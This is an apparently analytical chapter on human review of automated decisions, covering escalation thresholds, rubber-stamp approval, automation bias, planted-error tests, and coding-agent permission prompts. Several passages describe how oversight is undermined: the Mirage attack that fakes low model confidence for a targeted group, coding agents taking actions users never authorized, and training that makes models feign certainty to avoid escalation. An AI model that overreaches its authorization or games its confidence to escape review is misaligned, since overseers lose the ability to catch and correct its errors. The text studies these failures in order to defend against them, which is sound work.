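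These changes deal mainly with blackouts, but other events can still affect many cars at once. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, following gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets.

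### Clearing a burst

Marking a region as blacked out is a form of batching, in which a person answers a question once for many similar cases. If 90 of the reviewer's 100 extra cases depend on the same missing data feed, one half-hour decision could settle those 90. The remaining 10 would take about two hours to clear, compared with 20 hours for all 100. But a mistake then affects the whole batch. The assistant who answered "No" about the school bus misdirected one car, while a wrong instruction to the fleet could misdirect hundreds. A batch answer should therefore have a second reviewer and an expiry time, and the system should still escalate any case that differs from the rest.

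The lender shouldn't review the remaining cases simply in order of arrival. It could rank them by the expected savings from a review per minute of the underwriter's time, as long as it also sets a maximum wait so that low-ranked applicants are eventually reviewed. Ranking each case separately can miss how cases affect one another. Smith observed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might have to free one car before another could move. A car with no passenger may look unimportant but be urgent because it is blocking an ambulance.

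Adding a second reviewer would clear the 100-case backlog in under seven hours instead of 20, because the backlog would shrink by 15 cases an hour instead of 5. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, urged Waymo to expand its staff and make sure it can bring in a much larger workforce in emergencies. Emergency staff need training and regular practice beforehand, and they can't help with a twenty-minute burst if they take an hour to arrive.

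A safe default gives the operator time to apply the other remedies. If the cars could have pulled over whenever an answer took longer than, say, 30 seconds, the same backlog would have delayed passengers but blocked fewer streets. When the safe default also reaches capacity, as when there is nowhere left to park, the operator has to stop taking new cases. The alert for this should track the number of unanswered requests and the age of the oldest one, since both rise before the average waiting time does.

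### Learning from reviewed cases

Developers often use reviewers' decisions to retrain the model and adjust the threshold. These decisions are a biased sample, because reviewers label only the cases the system sends them. Lykouris and Weng (2024) call this selective sampling in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*.

In the lender's example month, the model would have been wrong on 50 of the 200 escalated files, and was wrong on 24 of the 800 it decided alone. A developer who looked only at the reviewed files would put the model's error rate at 25%, when it was 7.4% overall. Retraining on those files could help with applicants the model is unsure about, but it would supply no corrections for the 24 errors the model made confidently. It would also train the model on the underwriters' 30 mistakes in those files. If the underwriters saw the model's predictions, some of their labels may mostly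 repeat those predictions.

The bias can also reinforce itself. Suppose answers at a certain confidence level are right 60% of the time. There is an 8% chance that the first five a person checks will all be right. A system that uses this average as its estimate will put accuracy at 100%, stop escalating those answers and receive no more labels that could correct the estimate. A run of early errors has a less lasting effect because the system keeps escalating those answers and collecting labels.

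Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the labels so far. After five right answers out of five, a 95% lower bound is only 55%, so the system would keep sending cases to experts. On medical exam questions, when all 20 sampled answers from a small model agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time. A fixed entropy trigger would never have escalated those answers, so nobody would have discovered the errors. A policy that treated the level of agreement as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best learning policy. However, they assume that experts never make mistakes and that the model's accuracy at each level of agreement never changes, so a real system would have to keep sampling cases for expert review.

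The lender's random audit corrects the bias if developers weight each file by the number of decisions it represents. When the lender checks 81 of its 800 automatic decisions, each checked decision represents about ten, while each escalated file represents only itself. If the audit finds 2 or 3 errors, the estimate for all the automatic decisions is about 20 to 30, close to the true 24. Developers can use the same weights in retraining so that the model isn't trained mainly on the hardest fifth of applicants.

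Lenders also need to be careful when using override rates to set the threshold, because the rate can fall without the model improving. The underwriters reversed 40 of the 200 escalated decisions, or 20%. If that fell to 5%, the model might have improved enough to decide more cases alone. But the underwriters might instead have had a longer queue and less time for each file, or a new screen might have shown them the model's prediction. To distinguish these explanations, the lender can have a second underwriter decide a random sample of the escalated files without seeing the prediction or the first decision, then compare both underwriters' decisions with how the loans turn out.

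## How human review becomes a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp approves nearly everything, but so does a careful reviewer whose cases are nearly all sound. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 1,000 times in a month, and 30 of those requests would do harm. Three users might respond like this:

| What the user does | Approval rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
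| Examines every request | 97% | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 97% | About 1 | About 29 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When 97% of requests are sound, a reviewer who correctly judges every request has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects 3% at random, though the second is almost no use. Because the approval rate can't distinguish them, a rubber stamp is better defined as a review whose answer would have been the same whatever the request contained.

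A high approval rate may not mean that people have stopped supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In that data, experienced users let more actions through automatically than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

A reviewer's effort is also weak evidence that a review is effective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. An underwriter who spends twenty minutes confirming that every box on a form is filled in can miss a bad decision for the same reason.

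### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | What the reviewer does | What it looks like in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Adopts the system's proposal instead of forming a judgement | Accuracy drops when the proposal is wrong, compared with the same cases shown without one |
| Fatigue | Stops reading after many cases | The share of errors caught falls as the session goes on |
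| Rarity of real errors | Expects to find nothing and stops looking early | Even rested reviewers miss more errors, and raise fewer false alarms, when errors are rare |
| Time pressure | Skips the slow checks | Time per case and errors caught fall together when the queue grows |
| Blame for delay | Approves because a rejection brings complaints | Rejections fall near deadlines, even when the queue is short |

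Experience only partly protects against automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings, which were wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

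Fatigue includes ordinary tiredness and alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings after too many false alarms. A break should restore a tired reviewer, but it may do little for someone who has learned that the warnings don't matter.

Chow's rule helps explain how blame affects review. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the lender wants a close look at any file with more than a 5% chance of error. Suppose an underwriter takes the blame for every delay but for only one error in ten. The underwriter then bears an average of 10 per error and 5 per delay, so a close look is worthwhile for the underwriter only when the chance of error is above 50%.

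### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a planted-error test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which an agent asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous.

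The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a model that reads each command and blocks those it classifies as harmful, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If they had been as likely to catch these commands as any others, they would have caught about 16. The testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

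About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% caught it after 50 or more prompts. That looks like alert fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the command, because most of them approved it even early in a session.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone, while a permission prompt may concern an unfamiliar shell command. The gap shows that users don't approve everything they see, but it doesn't prove that they review plans well, since they may reject many plans only because they prefer another approach.

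*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found a similar split between types of review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often, so awareness of the danger is not enough to ensure close review. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative.

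Anthropic's result calls for caution, partly because the company was testing its own product, in an article announcing that the classifier would become the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. The article also gives no false-block rate for the experiment, and a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands.

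An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give a false-block rate, 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. The version it describes also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be between 8% and 30%.

Together, the two articles give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands and ten are dangerous. Users who behaved like the testers would answer 10,000 prompts and stop one or two of the ten. The classifier would stop about nine and block about 40 harmless commands. Most of those 40 blocks would cause little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

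Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as harmful as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. Users generally choose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work may explain some of the gap.

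Human reviewers did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven actions, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%, a difference that could easily be chance. The session was short, the prompts described actions in plain language, and 39% of the actions were out of bounds. These conditions are much easier for a reviewer than a long session with one dangerous command.

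Neither experiment tested an uncertainty threshold. Claude Code's manual prompts appear because a rule covers that type of action, however confident the model is. The 13.6% therefore measures how people handle a stream of mostly routine requests, and reviewers of uncertain cases might do better.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomized experiment on whether doctors notice when a normally reliable system goes wrong. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI system advising them was 96% accurate. Its advice was actually right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after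 that, and none of the last ten.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. With the unreliable advice, they did worse than unassisted doctors but better than the advice itself, so they weren't simply accepting all of it.

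Half the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the advice, and could then revise it. This common remedy for automation bias, which the previous section suggested for the lender, didn't help here. On the last ten sounds, this group's final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

The doctors' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so the decline came from their changing those answers after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their first answers also fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the system.

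The lender could therefore still ask the underwriter for a first judgement, but have a second underwriter decide whenever it conflicts with the model's. On the last ten heart sounds, where the advice was always wrong, this rule would have sent every case in which the doctor's first answer was right to a second doctor. But it would also require many second reviews when the system is working. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, the system 96%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 22% of cases, and the system is right in most of those.

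The experiment has clear limits. Each block had only ten sounds, the doctors had little other information about the patients, and reliability always fell in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue to the malfunction, which makes that block's results harder to interpret.

### Does an uncertain queue keep reviewers alert?

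An uncertainty trigger should help with at least one of the five causes, the rarity of real errors. In the lender's example month, the model was wrong on 25% of the escalated files and 7.4% of all files. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

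Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the later session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

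But reviewers who expect errors also see errors that aren't there. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists reread past mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, combined in one list.

| How radiologists read the mammograms | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
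| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 147 | 6 | 153 |
| List with 50% cancers, no AI | 72 | 124 | 196 |
| List with 50% cancers, with AI advice | 95 | 53 | 148 |

Without AI, the radiologists were more suspicious. They found 75 more cancers on the list but also recalled 118 more healthy women, so they made more errors in total. This is still an improvement if a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally harmful. The comparison is imperfect because different radiologists did the rereading, without access to earlier images or patient histories.

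Escalated cases also differ from a list with extra cancers added, because they are harder to judge as well as more often wrong. A reviewer who is more alert still can't read a smudged payslip. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give some reviewers every case and others only the uncertain ones, with the same wrong decisions in both queues, and compare how many errors each group caught and how many correct decisions it reversed.

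Sending people fewer cases does not by itself make them catch more errors. Yan also tested a version in which users set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but users blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions, compared with about 60% when they reviewed each action separately. Users had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-bounds actions that went ahead when prompted about them. However, the prompts were based on the type of action, so the actions users reviewed weren't necessarily more likely to be errors.

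Telling reviewers that an AI system has withheld its prediction can also change their decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were short of breath. An AI system predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and the clinicians chose the treatments. For one group, the software withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

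| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed that the message expressed no opinion, but some may still have read it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among the others. Simulations of escalation usually assume that people decide a withheld case as they would have without any AI, but these clinicians missed more treatments when the prediction was withheld.

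Errors are also rare in the random audit of automatic decisions, where only 3% of the lender's files are wrong. If auditors miss 30% of those errors, they will measure an error rate of 2.1%.

### Redesign the review or replace it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising a capable agent wears down the attention and skill needed to supervise it, because the reviewer spends long periods passively approving its actions. This extends Bainbridge's argument about process plants. Agents still need supervision while they run, because testing can't cover every sequence of actions and checking the final output misses some errors. The remedy they propose is to design agents around the reviewer.

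AI agents add a risk that Bainbridge's operators didn't face, because developers may use people's approvals to train an agent's next version. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries over ones that invite scrutiny, and errors will be harder for the next users to spot.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present related actions together, ask reviewers what assumption their approval depends on, and save its questions for decisions that need judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approval, which is difficult when a developer is supervising their own agent.

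One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorize steps in a plan that is already running. Another objection is that better explanations will be enough. The reply is that reading explanations takes attention, which prolonged use erodes, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust.

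This position paper doesn't test the package of measures it recommends. Much of its evidence on declining skill comes from people using AI in general, not from reviewers followed over months. It also proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, a design that failed in the heart-sound experiment.

Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence and replaced routine approval with an automated classifier, whose catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. But automated checkers have their own problems with rare errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 was told the error rate and then reviewed AI-written drafts. In almost every review it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the point where checking was worth its stated cost.

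The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks on matters that don't require judgement, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. They disagree about how well people could review under better conditions, and the August experiment can't settle this because it tested only ordinary prompts. A redesigned review that caught 60% of dangerous commands would have more than four times the testers' catch rate, but still a much lower rate than the classifier's.

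An experiment could compare redesigned review with the classifier by randomly assigning developers to ordinary prompts, one of the two, or both. Each group would face the same planted commands, some blatant and some subtle, and the researchers would count the errors caught, the harmless actions blocked and the time spent. The experiment would have to run for months to measure any loss of skill.

Human review may help most when it is unclear whether the user authorized an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorized. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users can immediately say whether they authorized an action, so the system could block clear dangers itself and ask the user when an action is dangerous and the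 permission is doubtful. This is a form of uncertainty trigger. In the example of 10,000 commands, even asking the user about everything the classifier blocked would mean about 49 questions. About 18% of them would concern a real danger, compared with 0.1% if the user reviewed every command.

Replacing routine approval also leaves a version of Bainbridge's problem. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person then has to review an agent that is behaving unusually, with little recent practice at reviewing it.

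### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant known errors. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback, and those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. Doctors can do poorly on such tests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

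The lender could plant 20 wrong proposals a month among its 200 escalated files, which would take about seven hours to review. It would have to make sure that no planted decision took effect. If the underwriters caught 12 of the 20, their true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%. If they caught 60 of 100 over five months, the range would narrow to between 50% and 70%.

The planted errors need to resemble the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that was present in only one display in ten. They found more of these Ts when the researchers planted extra displays containing a T and gave feedback on them. When the target could be a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained it. A lender that plants only forged payslips would mainly help its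 reviewers detect forged payslips.

Further experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets help because they make targets seem more common, not because of the feedback. Planted errors also make a test slightly overstate reviewers' usual performance, since reviewers may be less alert without them. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen.

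Time per case is easier to measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. But faster reviews aren't necessarily worse. In the mammography study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI advice cut reading time from 21 seconds to 13, and the radiologists missed more cancers but made fewer errors overall. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it.

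Agreement between independent reviewers is informative only after allowing for chance. Two underwriters who each override 20% of files at random will agree on 68% of them, and two who approve everything will agree on 100%. If each still overrode 20% but they agreed on 90%, that would be evidence that both were responding to something in the files, though they could be making the same mistake.

Majority votes can make a weak review worse. If three people each have a 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous command, and their decisions are independent, a majority will refuse it only 5% of the time. If any one of them could stop the command, they would stop it 35% of the time, but they would also raise more false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among students looking for cancerous blood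 cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed more.

In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, one unlabelled image in five showed a cancerous cell. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Asking for probabilities instead, and correcting them using images whose answers were known, cut the misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells.

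The lender also needs to know whether its overrides are right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. The model was wrong on 50 of the 200 escalated files, so an underwriting team that overrode only four could have corrected at most 8% of the model's mistakes. The actual team overrode 40 files and finished with 30 errors, so 30 of its overrides were right and 10 were wrong. If it had chosen 40 files at random, about 10 overrides would have been right and 30 wrong, leaving about 70 errors with the same override rate.

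That leaves 20 of the model's mistakes that the underwriters approved, and checking the overrides won't find them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, and requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. The lender approved the model's proposal on 160 escalated files, so a second underwriter who rechecked 40 of them without seeing the earlier decisions would find about five of the 20 mistakes.

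## How the trigger is gamed

Gaming a trigger means changing the measured uncertainty or the threshold without changing the quality of the decisions. The lender may be gaming its trigger if it escalates fewer files because someone raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, but not if it escalates fewer because its retrained model makes fewer mistakes.

### The operator

The quickest way to clear a backlog of reviews is to loosen the threshold. Suppose half of the lender's 200 escalated files have an entropy between 0.4 and 0.6 bits, and the model decides 89% of them correctly. Raising the threshold to 0.6 bits halves the underwriters' queue and adds about 11 errors to the automatic decisions.

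A manager can also meet a target for the number of reviews by choosing easy files. If head office wants a person to look at 20% of files, the manager can send the underwriters the easiest 20% and let the system decide the doubtful ones.

| | Threshold at 0.4 bits | Threshold loosened to 0.6 | 200 easiest files referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation rate | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Model's mistakes among the escalated files | 50 | 39 | 2 |
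| Errors in automatic decisions | 24 of 800 (3%) | 35 of 900 (3.9%) | 72 of 800 (9%) |

Loosening the threshold can be detected from the scores, because the escalation rate halves while the spread of entropies across the 1,000 files stays the same. A better model would have changed that spread. Referring easy files doesn't change the escalation rate, so a report to head office would show no problem. It can be detected from the override rate, which falls from 20% to about 1%, and from the escalated files, which have lower entropy than the ones the system kept. Planted errors wouldn't reveal either practice, because they test the reviewers and not the choice of files.

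The queue simulations showed that loosening the threshold when reviewers are busy can be good policy. It becomes gaming when the people responsible for the error rate don't know about it.

U.S. Bank used software to flag possible money laundering for investigators to review. The software relied on signs of risk rather than entropy, but the queue worked the same way. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged, and the bank's parent company accepted, that from about 2009 to 2014 the bank capped the number of alerts according to its staffing and resources. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, also found that no suitably independent person had validated the monitoring system. Regulators later alleged that the bank's own tests had shown suspicious funds going unreported because of the limits, and that it stopped the tests in April 2012. The penalties, which also covered other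 failings, came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018).

A limit based on staffing can be reasonable, as the lender's cap of 200 reviews showed. But U.S. Bank was legally required to monitor according to risk, and it had too few investigators to do so. Its cap hid that shortage by making suspicious payments look rarer than they were.

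### Uncertainty made to order

An operator can also change the uncertainty scores instead of the threshold. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a group of applicants without openly refusing them. The lender lowers its model's confidence in its predictions about them, which sends their files to a review with so many steps and demands that many applicants give up and regulators see few refusals.

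To show that this is feasible, they built an attack called Mirage. The operator trains the model as usual on everyone outside the target group. Inside the group, training pulls the probabilities towards an almost even split that still favours the right answer, which gets a probability of

ε + (1 − ε) / C

Here C is the number of possible answers, and ε sets how strongly the model still favours the right one. With two answers and ε at 0.2, the model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. The lender's 0.4-bit trigger would fire for nearly everyone in the group.

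In a test on loan data, an attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the dataset. The model was right about 93.6% of them before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the attack.

Checking the model's calibration can reveal the attack. If a model is 60% confident about 100 people, about 40 of its answers should be wrong, but in this group only about six would be. Rabanser and colleagues' check sorts an auditor's reference cases into bands by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. It raises an alert if the gap in any band exceeds a set tolerance. In the loan test, the gap in the targeted band was 11 percentage points, smaller than the 34 points the attack created, presumably because the band also contained applicants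 for whom the model's low confidence was justified.

The lender could give the auditor false confidence figures. The check prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The lender proves that its model produced the figures without showing the auditor the model. The proofs for the 9,000 loan cases would take about an hour on a laptop, at 0.42 seconds per case. For a model that predicts age from photographs of faces, the estimate was 333 seconds per case, or 18 days for 4,741 photographs.

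The check works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. Miscalibration also has innocent causes, so a failed check is a reason to investigate, not proof of intent. The average calibration error over all cases is a less dependable sign than the gap in one band. In a test on photographs, the target was willow trees, which made up 1% of the images. Changing the confidence on 1% of images can raise the average error by at most 2 points, but the error rose by nearly 12. The extra training must have changed the model's confidence on other images too, which a more careful operator might avoid.

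A milder attack is also harder to detect. With ε at 0.8, the model's confidence in the loan test would be about 90%, and the gap in the band was only 4 points. Rabanser and colleagues consider this attack less useful to a dishonest operator because many other applicants have similar scores. But it would be enough to exceed a lender's 0.4-bit threshold, since 90% confidence corresponds to 0.47 bits. An operator can therefore trigger review with less distortion of the scores when the threshold is stricter.

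### Training that rewards guessing

Training can also undermine the trigger without anyone intending it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood.

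Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. For the other 30, one model outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets six right and 24 wrong. The model that guesses scores 76 points to the other's 70, so a developer who chooses by score will pick it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

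p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero when

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

Cancelling −pt on both sides leaves p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula. With a target of 75%, the guesser in the example would score 76 − 72 = 4, and the other model would still score 70.

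The proposal is Chow's rule on a different scale. When an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 95%, and the matching penalty for a wrong answer is 19 points. Unlike older penalties for wrong answers, the proposal would give the model the target, so one model could do well at every target. It would also apply the scoring to the main benchmarks instead of a separate hallucination test that developers can ignore.

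The incentive to guess is hard to dispute, but the paper doesn't measure how much overconfidence it causes. Guessing doesn't necessarily defeat an entropy trigger. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday may still spread its probability over hundreds of dates, and the high entropy would send the answer to a reviewer. The trigger fails if training also concentrates the probability on a few answers.

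### What reinforcement learning does to the scores

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning often leads a model to concentrate its probability on one answer. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers, and the ones that earn a reward become more likely. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a model can earn the maximum reward for correctness by putting all its probability on a single right answer. It would earn just as much by spreading the probability over several right answers, so the reward neither requires nor discourages this concentration.

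After an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics problems, its average confidence on a 2024 competition rose from about 88% to above 98%, and its overconfidence grew from 31 to 36 points. The variance of its confidence fell by more than 80%, which makes it harder for a threshold to separate answers that need review from those that don't.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Before training, the model generally gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Rewarding low entropy made the effect worse and rewarding high entropy reduced it, which suggests that the loss of entropy is at least part of the cause. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search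 agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

Developers may accept the loss because performance often improves as entropy falls, as it did in the experiments in *No Free Lunch* (2025). But the trade can sometimes be avoided. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on one mathematics competition still rose, and ended higher than it did without the adjustment.

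Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared two rewards on questions that require facts from several documents. The first was given only for right answers. The second also subtracted the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

| Model | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
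| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Paid for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Brier score subtracted | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Rewarding only right answers reduced the calibration error on the trained task but increased it on other tasks. The reduction probably came from accuracy rising to match confidence that was already high. Even on the trained task, stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 50% of the time, so a threshold based on it would have been no better than picking cases at random. When the reward included the Brier score, the figure was 69%.

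When the trigger is gamed this way, the escalation rate falls after a model update but the error rate doesn't. To check for this, the lender can run the old and new models on the same past files, set aside the 200 that each model is least confident about, and compare the errors among the rest. If the new model makes no fewer errors but escalates only 60 files at the usual threshold, its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

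A developer could damage the trigger more directly by penalizing the model for each escalation. The model can then avoid the penalty by appearing certain, even when it is wrong.

### The person affected by the decision

People whose cases the system decides can tailor their submissions to look certain and avoid human review, or to trigger so many reviews that the reviewers are overwhelmed. The lender can detect the second tactic from a burst of similar escalations. But a case that falsely looks certain never enters the review queue, so the lender will probably find it only through its random audit.

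### Defences and their limits

The lender can fix its threshold in writing before anyone sees the month's results. Otherwise, a manager who wants a looser threshold only has to wait for an audit that happens to find few errors. If the true error rate is 3%, a monthly sample of 81 files will contain no more than one error in about three months out of ten. A fixed threshold can become outdated as applicants change, so the lender should also decide in advance when it will reconsider and what evidence would justify a change. Fixing the number of reviews instead of a target error rate lets errors increase with risk, because reviews can't increase to catch them. U.S. Bank's software, for example, flagged only a "predetermined number" of transactions, according to FinCEN.

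A log of threshold changes should record the old and new values, who made the change, why, and how long the queue was that day. An auditor can then check whether the threshold tends to loosen when the queue is long. Retraining the model, recalibrating it or switching the units of uncertainty from bits to nats also changes which files are escalated, even if the threshold stays at 0.4. The log should include those changes too, with the escalation rate before and after each one on the same set of files.

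Someone who doesn't have to clear the queue should set the threshold. At the lender, that means a risk officer rather than the underwriting manager, who would gain whenever it was loosened. But the risk officer may set the threshold so strictly that underwriters get too many cases, tire and approve everything. Separating the roles also achieves little if someone else controls staffing, because no threshold can make up for too few underwriters. The officer therefore needs the authority to ask for more staff or stop taking applications, and no one person should be able to cancel the random audit.

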